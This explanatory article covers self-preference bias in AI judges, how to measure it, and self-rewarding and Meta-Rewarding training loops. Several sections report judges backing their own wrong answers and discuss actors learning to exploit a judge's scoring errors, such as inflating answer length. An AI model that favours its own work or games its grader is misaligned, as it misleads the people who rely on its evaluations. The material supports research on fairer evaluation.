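# Training and checking AI judges to reduce self-preference: meta-judging, impartiality training and calibration

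## What does it mean to train or check the judge?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two answers. Researchers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a sensible tone, can't be checked against an answer key. The model that writes the answers is called the actor. Often the same model is both judge and actor. When they are different models, they may still come from the same developer or have learned from much of the same text.

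*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes the usual formats for judging. A judge may compare two outputs and name the better one, rate a single output on a numeric scale, or work through a rubric, a list of criteria that an output either meets or fails. The verdict can depend heavily on small choices in the set-up, such as which output comes first. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), swapping the order of two news summaries made GPT-4 reverse its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Careful researchers therefore ask every question twice, once in each order, and either average the results or call a tie when they conflict.

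Some of the judge's verdicts become evaluation results, such as a win rate, a place on a leaderboard, or a claim that one medical chatbot is safer than another. Others become reward, the signal a training algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A biased judge misranks systems when its verdicts are used for evaluation. When they are used as reward, the actor being trained learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Pombal and colleagues warn that this can create a feedback loop, in which a model gets better at earning high scores from itself but no better at the task.

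### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that, as a language model, it cannot see the objects around the user, and then lists ten things. GPT-3.5-Turbo just lists ten things. The human rater preferred the plain list, as did GPT-3.5-Turbo when acting as judge, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer contains a mistake, so the disagreement is about style. GPT-4 showed the same tendency overall. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

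The definition needs the words "beyond what their quality warrants" because a strong model that compares itself with a weak one ought to pick itself most of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated warranted from unwarranted self-preference by using mathematics, coding and factual questions, where the right answer is known. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer over the correct one in 86% of cases. This is illegitimate self-preference, a judge's preference for its own answer when that answer is the worse one. Such cases are rare for a capable model, so they are easy to miss in an average.

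Family bias is the same tendency towards models from the judge's own developer or lineage. Recent systems show both effects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was almost three positions. Judges also raised their family's answers by 1.27 positions, but that figure includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much they favour other models in the family. These gaps are measured against other models' rankings. The physician review was not finished, and doctors might agree with a judge that differs from the rest.

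### Why a judge might favour itself

The most literal explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognises its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and that when fine-tuning made models better at recognising their own writing, they also preferred it more.

Wataoka and colleagues attribute self-preference to familiarity, which they measure by perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns high probability to each successive word. A model's own writing nearly always has low perplexity for that model, since it wrote the text by choosing probable words. The researchers took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared and sorted them by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They then checked, at each level of difference, how often the model and the human raters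 chose the same answer. Four of the six models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, when perplexity was equal, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. On this account, self-preference is a special case of a preference for predictable text, and a judge would also favour another writer's text if it resembled its own.

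The experiment left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI's models did not expose the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which showed the same tendency. Pombal and colleagues also found a bias that predictability does not explain. They looked at programs that had failed a test and counted how often a judge wrongly passed them. Among outputs with the lowest perplexity, judges still passed their own failed programs 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. When they split the judges' own programs by whether the judge recognized them, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for the rest.

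The judge may simply be repeating the mistakes it made as an author. A model that has learned a false statement will write it and then mark it as true. This can happen without any preference for its own work, and it favours any author who makes the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges passed other models' wrong answers when they agreed with them, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Much apparent self-preference may come from these repeated errors, or from guessing on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) attributes 89.6% of the effect measured in earlier studies to the judge's uncertainty.

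The causes remain in dispute, and one experiment suggests that there is more than one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and the same ten then judged the selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But when a label described a selection as the judge's "own", scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than when the label said "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. In contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that showing real model names slightly weakened the bias, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, perhaps because a model does not reliably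 connect a product name with itself. Most of the bias in the medical study was present even with the names hidden, so hiding names will not eliminate it.

The best way to reduce self-preference depends on its main cause. Disguising the author helps if the judge favors text it recognizes as its own. It helps less if the judge prefers predictable text, and a second model with similar training may share that preference. Making a judge more impartial does not help if it does not know the right answer.

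### How verdicts become training

Most methods for changing a judge start from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Older methods fit a separate reward model to these pairs, then train the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against a reference copy of the model from before training. The adjustment is largest where the model currently ranks the rejected output above the chosen one, and a single parameter controls how far the model may drift from the reference copy.

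Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses scores instead of pairs. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, each output receives a reward, and training makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the group average replaces a critic, a second model of about the same size that would otherwise estimate the expected reward. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

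Both methods work on any text, so they can train the actor on its answers or the judge on its judgments. Suppose a model writes four verdicts on the same pair of answers and two of them match the gold label, the verdict that a study treats as correct. GRPO can give those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the model will become more likely to use the reasoning that led to the matching verdicts. The gold label may come from people, a known answer or a panel of other models, and the judge will pick up the habits of that source.

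### The self-rewarding loop

In January 2024 Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, showed how far a model could get by grading its own work. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written those judgments, and the researchers kept only the ones that ranked answers as people had. Then the loop started:

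1. A fixed helper model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model, now with judging instructions, scores each answer out of five. It does so three times, and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, DPO trains the model on all the pairs, and the resulting model begins the next round.

After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became slightly better at judging, ordering pairs of answers as people did 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7% before the loop. Most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, when training on the initial judging examples, which used human rankings, raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Every training pair inside the loop consisted of answers, so the loop didn't train the judge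 directly. Its judging improved as a side effect of better instruction-following.

The loop's effect on self-preference is less clear, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure it. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so if it scored all its own writing higher by the same amount, the bonus would cancel out. But if it preferred the more typical of its own answers, each round of DPO would push it further toward its typical writing. The average length of the answers more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues point to the known link between length and estimated quality, and leave open whether the model had begun to exploit its own scoring.

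### Ways to work on the judge

One remedy is to add a meta-judge, a model (possibly the judge itself) that evaluates judgments instead of answers. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) describe a meta-judge as receiving the prompt, the answers and the judge's evaluation, then validating, criticising or correcting that evaluation. In a method called Meta-Rewarding, a single model serves as actor, judge and meta-judge in turn. Developers can also train a separate checker on expert labels, which adds knowledge that the judge may lack.

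Other methods train the judge directly. They train it on pairs of good and bad judgments, or reward verdicts that match a gold label, sometimes with examples built to teach it to ignore an answer's length, position or authorship. The result depends heavily on external labels, which come from outside the model being trained, because without them the judge can learn only from its own judgments.

The last approach, calibration, adjusts the judge's scores without changing the judge. It compares the scores for a sample of answers with human grades or known answers, then adjusts them to match the observed rate of agreement. For example, if people accept only 60% of the answers that a judge rates 90% likely to be right, calibration lowers that 90% to 60%. Using a single correction for all models removes general leniency but not favouritism, because a judge's scores can be right on average while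 being too high for one model and too low for another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore recommends calibrating each combination of judge and judged model separately.

If GPT-4 stops voting for its own disclaimer about the blue items after one of these remedies, the bias may be gone. But if the meta-judge is also GPT-4, it may have approved of the disclaimer all along, and the vote may have changed for some other reason. If the training labels came from another model, the judge may have replaced its own preferences with that model's. The test may also be flawed. Pombal and colleagues found this on a medical benchmark without an answer key, where their gold labels were the majority vote of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. Measured against those labels, GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed its own failures no more often than those of unrelated models. When they rebuilt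 the panel without OpenAI's models, it wrongly passed its own failures 1.26 times as often as those of unrelated models.

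## How can one tell that a judge has become less partial to itself?

If a judge picks its own answer in a smaller share of comparisons after training, that doesn't prove it has become less partial to itself. The share also depends on how good the judge's answers and the rival answers are, and both can change while the judge's partiality stays the same. The share is still the easiest measure to collect, since it requires neither human labels nor an answer key.

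On Ansari and colleagues' medical questions, for example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also put Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons. Its answers were the weakest of the eight models', and it still ranked them about a third of a place higher than the other judges did.

In a second experiment in the same study, the eight models each played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, then ranked the transcripts, cut off after two, four, six or eight turns. Qwen3.5-122B preferred its own transcript in 72.6% of comparisons at two turns and in 29.9% at eight. If someone had trained the judge between those two measurements, the training would have appeared very successful. But the drop occurred without any training. Qwen's consultations went from the best of the eight to the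 worst as they got longer, and at every length Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did.

### Subtracting what the answers deserve

The obvious fix is to compare how often a judge picks its own answers with how often they deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the deserved rate from gold labels, which it gets by polling three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time under the gold labels, so if anything Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's choices only with those of Llama, which picked Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

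Their model of a verdict also points to a trap in this measure. Write δ for the amount by which the judge's answer is better than the rival's, and b for the bonus the judge gives itself. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), so the measured bias is the average of

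σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A bonus of 0.4 raises how often the judge picks its own answer from 50% to about 60% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% when its own answer leads by 3. The same judge therefore appears much less biased when one answer is much better, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same rivals both times.

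### Two errors that can cancel

Roytburg and colleagues start from the same difference, between how often the judge picks itself and how often it should, and split it into two parts. Accuracy here means the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. The legitimate rate is how often the judge picks its own answer in those cases. The illegitimate rate is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Then

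bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate).

The first term is credit that the judge gives itself without deserving it. The second is credit that it deserves and withholds.

Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of comparisons, and it picks its own answer in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the rest. It wrongly picks its own answer in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. Its bias is therefore 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, which is the difference between the 70% of comparisons in which it picks its own answer and the 60% in which it should.

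Because the bias is calculated by subtraction, it would fall to zero if training made this judge so severe on its own answers that the legitimate rate dropped from 0.9 to about 0.73. The judge would still choose its own worse answer four times in ten, but rejecting good answers of its own would offset this in the score. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues run their tests on the illegitimate rate alone.

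The split may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that overall bias shrank with size, from 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with known answers and found that stronger models were more inclined to favour their own wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B did so 73% of the time, although it picked itself in only 52% of all comparisons. A strong model is seldom wrong, so a high illegitimate rate gets little weight in the overall figure. For example, with an accuracy of 0.9, a legitimate rate of 0.97 and an illegitimate rate of 0.8, the overall bias is only about 0.05. The two studies also used different tasks and opponents, so the split is probably only part of the explanation.

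The word "legitimate" also refers to two different measures. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-picks on mathematics were correct. The legitimate rate in the formula is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was better. A strong author scores well on the first measure almost automatically, because most of its answers are correct.

### Another model's wrong answer

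Even the illegitimate rate mixes partiality with incompetence, because a judge that can't solve a problem may back a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore define self-preference as an excess: how much more likely a judge is to back its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. They measure it in four steps:

1. Collect the questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to the gold label.
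2. For each question, find other models whose answers also lost to that reference answer.
3. Have the judge compare each of these losing answers with the reference answer, in both orders, and record the probability it gives to a vote for the loser.
4. Subtract the average of those probabilities from the probability it gave to a vote for its own losing answer.

If the judge in the example backs other models' wrong answers at a rate of 0.33, only 0.40 − 0.33 = 0.07 is due to self-preference. The other 0.33 is ordinary misjudgment. Now suppose training lowers the two rates to 0.25 and 0.18. The judge has become more accurate, but it is exactly as partial as before because the difference between the rates is still 0.07. The illegitimate rate has fallen by more than a third and the overall bias has gone from 0.10 to 0.04, but neither drop shows that the judge has become less partial to itself.

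Roytburg and colleagues added this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including both Chen studies and Panickssery and colleagues' work on news summaries. The reproductions covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluated pairs. Roytburg and colleagues attributed 89.6% of the measured bias in these reproductions to uncertainty, and only about half of the findings stayed statistically significant. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no bias or favoured the other models' losing answers.

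On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, only two of eleven judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, compared with seven on MMLU. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that post-training biases models toward certain styles of persuasion, which then affects how they judge explanations. Sample size explains some of the gap between the two tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's excess was similar on both, at 9.4 points on MATH500 and 10.3 on MMLU, but the MATH500 figure rests on 29 wrong answers, compared with 111 for MMLU, and just missed significance. Llama 3.3 70B's excess differed much more, from slightly negative on MATH500 to 23.3 points on MMLU.

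An average can hide differences between judges. On MATH500, the control cut the illegitimate rate by 98.8% on average. The same average for the eleven MMLU judges is about 93%, but it is that high because judges that favoured other models' wrong answers offset those that favoured their own. The control also changes which judges look worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower illegitimate rates (25.8%) but the largest excess (10.3 points).

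One proposed remedy, having judges reason before giving a verdict, has already been tested this way. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's illegitimate rate was slightly lower with reasoning than without (46.6% against 49.7%), but its excess was twice as large (18.9 points against 9.4). Those figures come from 148 and 29 wrong answers respectively, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

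It is harder to say what the control removes. Roytburg and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty, and show that on questions a judge got wrong, its votes are about equally uncertain whether it is judging its own answer or another model's. But the subtraction removes anything that affects both wrong answers equally, including a mistake the judge shares with the other model. When the two mistakes differ, the subtraction leaves in the judge's preference for the answer it reached. A judge that reached C will favor its own C over the correct answer more readily than it favors another model's D, even if authorship has no effect on its votes.

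To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the control to models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Across the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B's stayed near 12, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. So favoring a particular wrong answer can't fully explain the excess in these large models.

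The control is weaker on open-ended tasks, because it compares the judge's losing answers with other models' losing answers rather than with equally wrong ones. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less favourable to its own losing news summaries than to those of other models. Those models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are both newer than GPT-4 and may have written better losing summaries.

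Gold labels are also less reliable on such tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their gold labels with human labels on 100 pairs of answers. The win rates were close, 66% by the gold labels and 63% by the human ones, but the two sets of labels agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The illegitimate rate depends on each label, so such disagreements can distort it. If a quarter of the cases labelled as losses were really wins, the judge in the example would show an illegitimate rate of 0.525 instead of 0.40 without being any more partial. When gold labels come from models, those models may also share the judge's preferences.

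### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of ten. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it, and scored 9.25 and 9.375.

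Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and a self-pick counted only if the model chose its own answer both times. A fair judge would score below 50% on this measure because its choice would sometimes change with the order. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the rate at which the judge chooses a designated answer in both orders when both answers come from other models.

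Of the 20 models, 17 showed a significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine against them. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. In the medical study, by contrast, all eight judges favoured themselves, including two newer Claude models.

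The baseline may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues intend it to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but as they define it, it can't do that fully. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the designated one once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice. This corrects for indecision, but not for a judge that likes long answers and also writes them. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it prefers a style it doesn't write in.

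A bias score near zero can also come from a judge that can't tell better answers from worse ones. A training method that ruined a judge would therefore do very well if tested only on equal-quality pairs. Yang and colleagues check for this separately with 100 pairs whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points, and require the judge to pick the better answer in 80% of them. Llama 3.2 3B had the bias closest to zero of all 20 models, −0.001, but picked the better answer 51% of the time and almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Seven models failed the check, and only three passed it with a bias within 0.08 of zero.

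The label "equal" is also rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the threshold. Three human experts agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of a set of deliberately difficult pairs. The extreme results don't depend on the exact threshold, though. As it rose from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's bias fell from 0.336 to 0.266, and Claude's stayed close to −0.2.

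### One answer, several judges

Two other designs from 2026 keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues take the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight judges rank the same text, so its quality cancels out and no gold label is needed. The gap averages 1.22 places and ranges from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, Sol put its own answers between first and second place, while the other judges put them between fourth and fifth.

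A judge's rankings show self-preference better than its scores do, because scores also reflect how strictly it marks overall. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of five lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, since it marked other models' answers even more strictly.

But the other judges' rankings limit how much a judge can raise its own rank. They already placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could gain at most one place by favouring itself, and its measured bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum. Its figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Sol's, and a judge could lower its own figure just by writing better answers. The measure also depends on the panel. If the other seven judges are wrong about an answer and its author is right, the author still looks biased.

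*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with human ones. Its benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with a person's preference for each pair on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality. For a judge and a related author, the researchers calculate how much more often the judge prefers that author's answers than people do. They then subtract the same excess for six unrelated control judges, because models share preferences that people lack. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance).

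Nine of the twelve pairings of judge and author showed a bias of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Only two pairings tested a judge on its own answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down by 3.2. The other ten pairings measure family bias, which also varies. GPT-4o-mini marked down answers from GPT-4, an older model from the same family, by 7.0 points.

Human labels largely cancel out when a measure of self-preference subtracts both people's preferences and those of control judges. Suppose a judge prefers a related model's answers in 60% of pairs, people do in 50% and the control judges do in 56%. The judge exceeds people by 10 points and the controls exceed them by 6, so the difference is 4, the same as 60 − 56. The human figure cancels whenever the judge and the controls rule on the same pairs, and affects the result only where some judges failed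 to give a usable verdict. The final figure therefore compares models with each other, as in the medical study, and can't reveal a taste that all the models share. The judge's excess over people, before the controls are subtracted, is a better indication of whether it agrees with people.

### What a claim of debiasing should report

Every one of these measures can improve, or look good from the start, for reasons other than a fair judge.

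| Measure | What it requires | How it can be low in a partial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of self-picks | Verdicts only | The judge's answers are weak, or its rivals are strong |
| Self-picks minus deserved picks | Gold labels | The judge also rejects its own good answers, or the contests are lopsided |
| Excess on worse answers | Gold labels and other models' losing answers | The comparison answers come from relatives that the judge also favours |
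| Equal-quality pairs | Quality scores | The judge changes its verdict with the order, or dislikes its own style |
| Rank gap | A panel of other judges | The answer is already near the top, or the panel shares the judge's taste |
| Gap from control judges | Unrelated judges | The controls share the judge's taste |

Evaluators should report the excess on worse answers before and after training, because it most directly distinguishes a fairer judge from a more accurate one. They should also report accuracy and the legitimate rate, since a judge that guesses or indiscriminately rejects its own work can also have a small excess. They should use known answers or human labels to determine which answer is worse. On open-ended tasks without enough human labels, the rank gap is a reasonable substitute, provided that the panel stays the same and includes no models related to the judge.

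The questions, the rival answers and the comparison answers should also stay the same between the two measurements. The judge's own answers are harder to hold fixed, because training can change how a model writes as well as how it judges. Its "own answers" could be those it wrote before training or those it writes now. A judge might stop favouring the old ones and start favouring the new, and only a test on both would reveal this. Answers from related models need a separate count for the same reason. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving related models out of the comparison made little difference to their results, but a judge newly trained on a related model's labels may behave differently.

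The test is hard to run on strong judges because they give so few wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 on MATH500, which was enough to detect an excess of 20 points. Showing that training had cut an excess from seven points to three would probably take hundreds of wrong answers.

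## How does a model learn to judge by ranking its own judgments?

The self-rewarding loop trained the model only on its answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier loop, had the model compare its own judgments as well as its answers, and trained it on both. They suspected that the earlier loop would soon stall. If the model's judging doesn't improve along with its answers, its scores stop separating good answers from better ones, and it may learn to write answers that exploit its mistakes as a judge.

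Ranking the answers is easy in such a loop, because the judge has already scored them. The judgments have no scores, so the model also acts as meta-judge, reading two judgments of the same answer and choosing which is more accurate. No person or stronger model takes part once the loop is running. The process is circular, but it could still work, because the model may find it easier to spot a careless judgment than to avoid writing one, and many rough comparisons can add up to a fairly reliable ranking. More comparisons won't correct the model's consistent errors, because the meta-judge will repeat them.

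### One round of training

A full round, with both kinds of training, goes like this:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every answer 11 times. Each judgment consists of a short explanation and a score out of five, and the average of the scores becomes the answer's score.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same prompt form a preference pair for the actor.
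4. For each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores vary most goes on to the next step.
5. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and names the more accurate one.
6. A rating formula turns the wins into one number per judgment. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair for the judge.
7. DPO trains the model on both sets of pairs, and the resulting model begins the next round.

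Step 4 selects answers that the judge is unsure about. If all 11 judgments gave an answer four points, comparing them would teach the model little about scoring. The comparisons also take a lot of computation. 11 judgments make 55 pairs, and each pair is compared in both orders, so a single prompt requires 110 comparisons. Wu and colleagues settled on 11 after early experiments in which more judgments did not bring the average score closer to human opinion.

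The judge and the meta-judge use the same rubric, which the researchers took from the older loop. An answer earns the fourth of five points if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A meta-judge that applies this faithfully will favor judgments that reward an answer for sounding like an AI. The rubric therefore favors machine-written text, in addition to any such preference the model has of its own.

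### From comparisons to ratings

Like other judges, the meta-judge is swayed by the order in which it reads things. Asking in both orders helps, and Wu and colleagues also give less weight to wins from the favoured position. Let w₁ be the number of comparisons in which the judgment in first position wins, and w₂ the number in which the judgment in second position wins. The weights are

ω₁ = w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) and ω₂ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂).

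A judgment m scores ω₁ against a judgment n if it wins from first position, and ω₂ if it wins from second position. The total, B(m,n), ranges from zero to one. Ties and unreadable verdicts score nothing.

These credits then become Elo scores, named after the rating system for chess players. Each judgment m has a rating ε(m), and the model of a contest is that m beats n with probability σ(ε(m) − ε(n)), where σ is the same logistic function as before. The ratings are the numbers that make the observed wins most likely, which means that they maximise the sum, over all ordered pairs of judgments, of

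B(m,n) × log σ(ε(m) − ε(n)).

For a small example, go back to the user who wanted a list of blue items and got a disclaimer first. Suppose the model writes three judgments of that answer. Judgment A gives it four points, since the disclaimer makes it plain that an AI assistant is speaking. Judgment B gives it three. Judgment C gives it two and calls the disclaimer useless. The meta-judge then makes six comparisons:

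| First position | Second position | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | A | B |
| A | C | A |
| C | A | A |
| B | C | B |
| C | B | C |

The judgment in first position wins five times out of six, so ω₁ = 1/6 and ω₂ = 5/6. A and B each score 1/6 against the other, as do B and C. A beats C from both positions, so it scores 1/6 + 5/6 = 1 and C scores 0. The best-fitting ratings are 1.17 for A, 0 for B and −1.17 for C. Only the differences matter, so the middle rating can be set to zero. Without the weights, the ratings would be 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The weights widen the gaps because the two pairs whose winner depended on position count as weaker evidence than the pair whose winner didn't.

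DPO now receives the judging prompt with judgment A as the chosen text and judgment C as the rejected one, including their explanations and scores. Judgment B isn't used. The model becomes more likely to write judgments like A, although the human rater in the original case preferred the list without the disclaimer. This invented example shows that the formula removes much of the effect of position but doesn't correct any preference the model has in all its roles.

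### Keeping the text short

To offset the judge's preference for long answers, Wu and colleagues use a parameter ρ, between zero and one, that sets how close two scores must be to count as equally good. Suppose the average scores for a prompt run from 3.0 to 4.5 and ρ is 0.4. The top band covers the upper 40% of that range, from 3.9 upwards, and the shortest answer in it becomes the chosen one. The bottom band reaches up to 3.6, and the longest answer in it becomes the rejected one. A short answer that scores 4.0 can therefore be chosen over a longer one that scores 4.5.

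The meta-judge also favored long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a fixed length, 1,100 in the first round and 1,000 in the second.

The controls kept answers close to 2,000 characters through all four rounds, and switching off the control on answers in the last round raised the average from 2,003 to 2,212. But the training loop did not produce either control. The researchers knew about length bias from earlier work and corrected it by hand, which isn't possible for a bias that nobody has thought of.

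### Did the answers improve?

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it as a judge on answers that people had ranked, so the method uses human labels, but not inside the loop. They then ran four rounds, including pairs of judgments only in the first two because the meta-judge's biases were growing and its preference for one position hindered further progress. For comparison, they ran the older loop from the same starting point, also with length control.

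| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Agreement with GPT-4, fixed pairs | Agreement with GPT-4, self-chosen pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| After fine-tuning as a judge | 25.5% | 24.2% | 51.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Loop without meta-judge, round 4 | 35.5% | 27.3% | 53.0% | 64.4% | 61.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 32.7% | 27.4% | 55.1% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
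| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 39.4% | 29.1% | 57.4% | 64.5% | 63.0% |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers to 805 everyday requests beat GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for a model of this size. The final score is slightly above the 38.8% of SPPO, a similar method that started from the same model but took its rewards from an outside model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. Scores rose in 17 of 18 categories of request, but the gains were slight in mathematics, as one would expect if a judge can't rank solutions to problems it can't solve.

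It is less certain how much of this gain came from the meta-judge. Most of it also appears in the older loop, which reached 35.5%. The two loops were only 0.6 points apart after three rounds, and the gap widened to almost four points in the fourth, when neither was training on judgments. A better judge could cause this delay by picking better answer pairs. But the loops also used different values of ρ, the length setting. The older loop kept ρ at zero until the last round and then used 0.1, while Meta-Rewarding used 0.32 from the second round and 0.4 in the last. When the researchers raised ρ to 0.3 in the older loop's last round, its win rate rose only to 35.8%, so the setting in that round probably doesn't explain the gap. They did not report results for a higher ρ in the earlier rounds.

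Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions, gives weaker support. Meta-Rewarding ended at 29.1%, while the older loop peaked at 28.2% and ended a round later at 27.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Of Meta-Rewarding's total rise of 8.5 points, 3.6 came from the initial fine-tuning on human rankings, before the model had ranked any of its own judgments.

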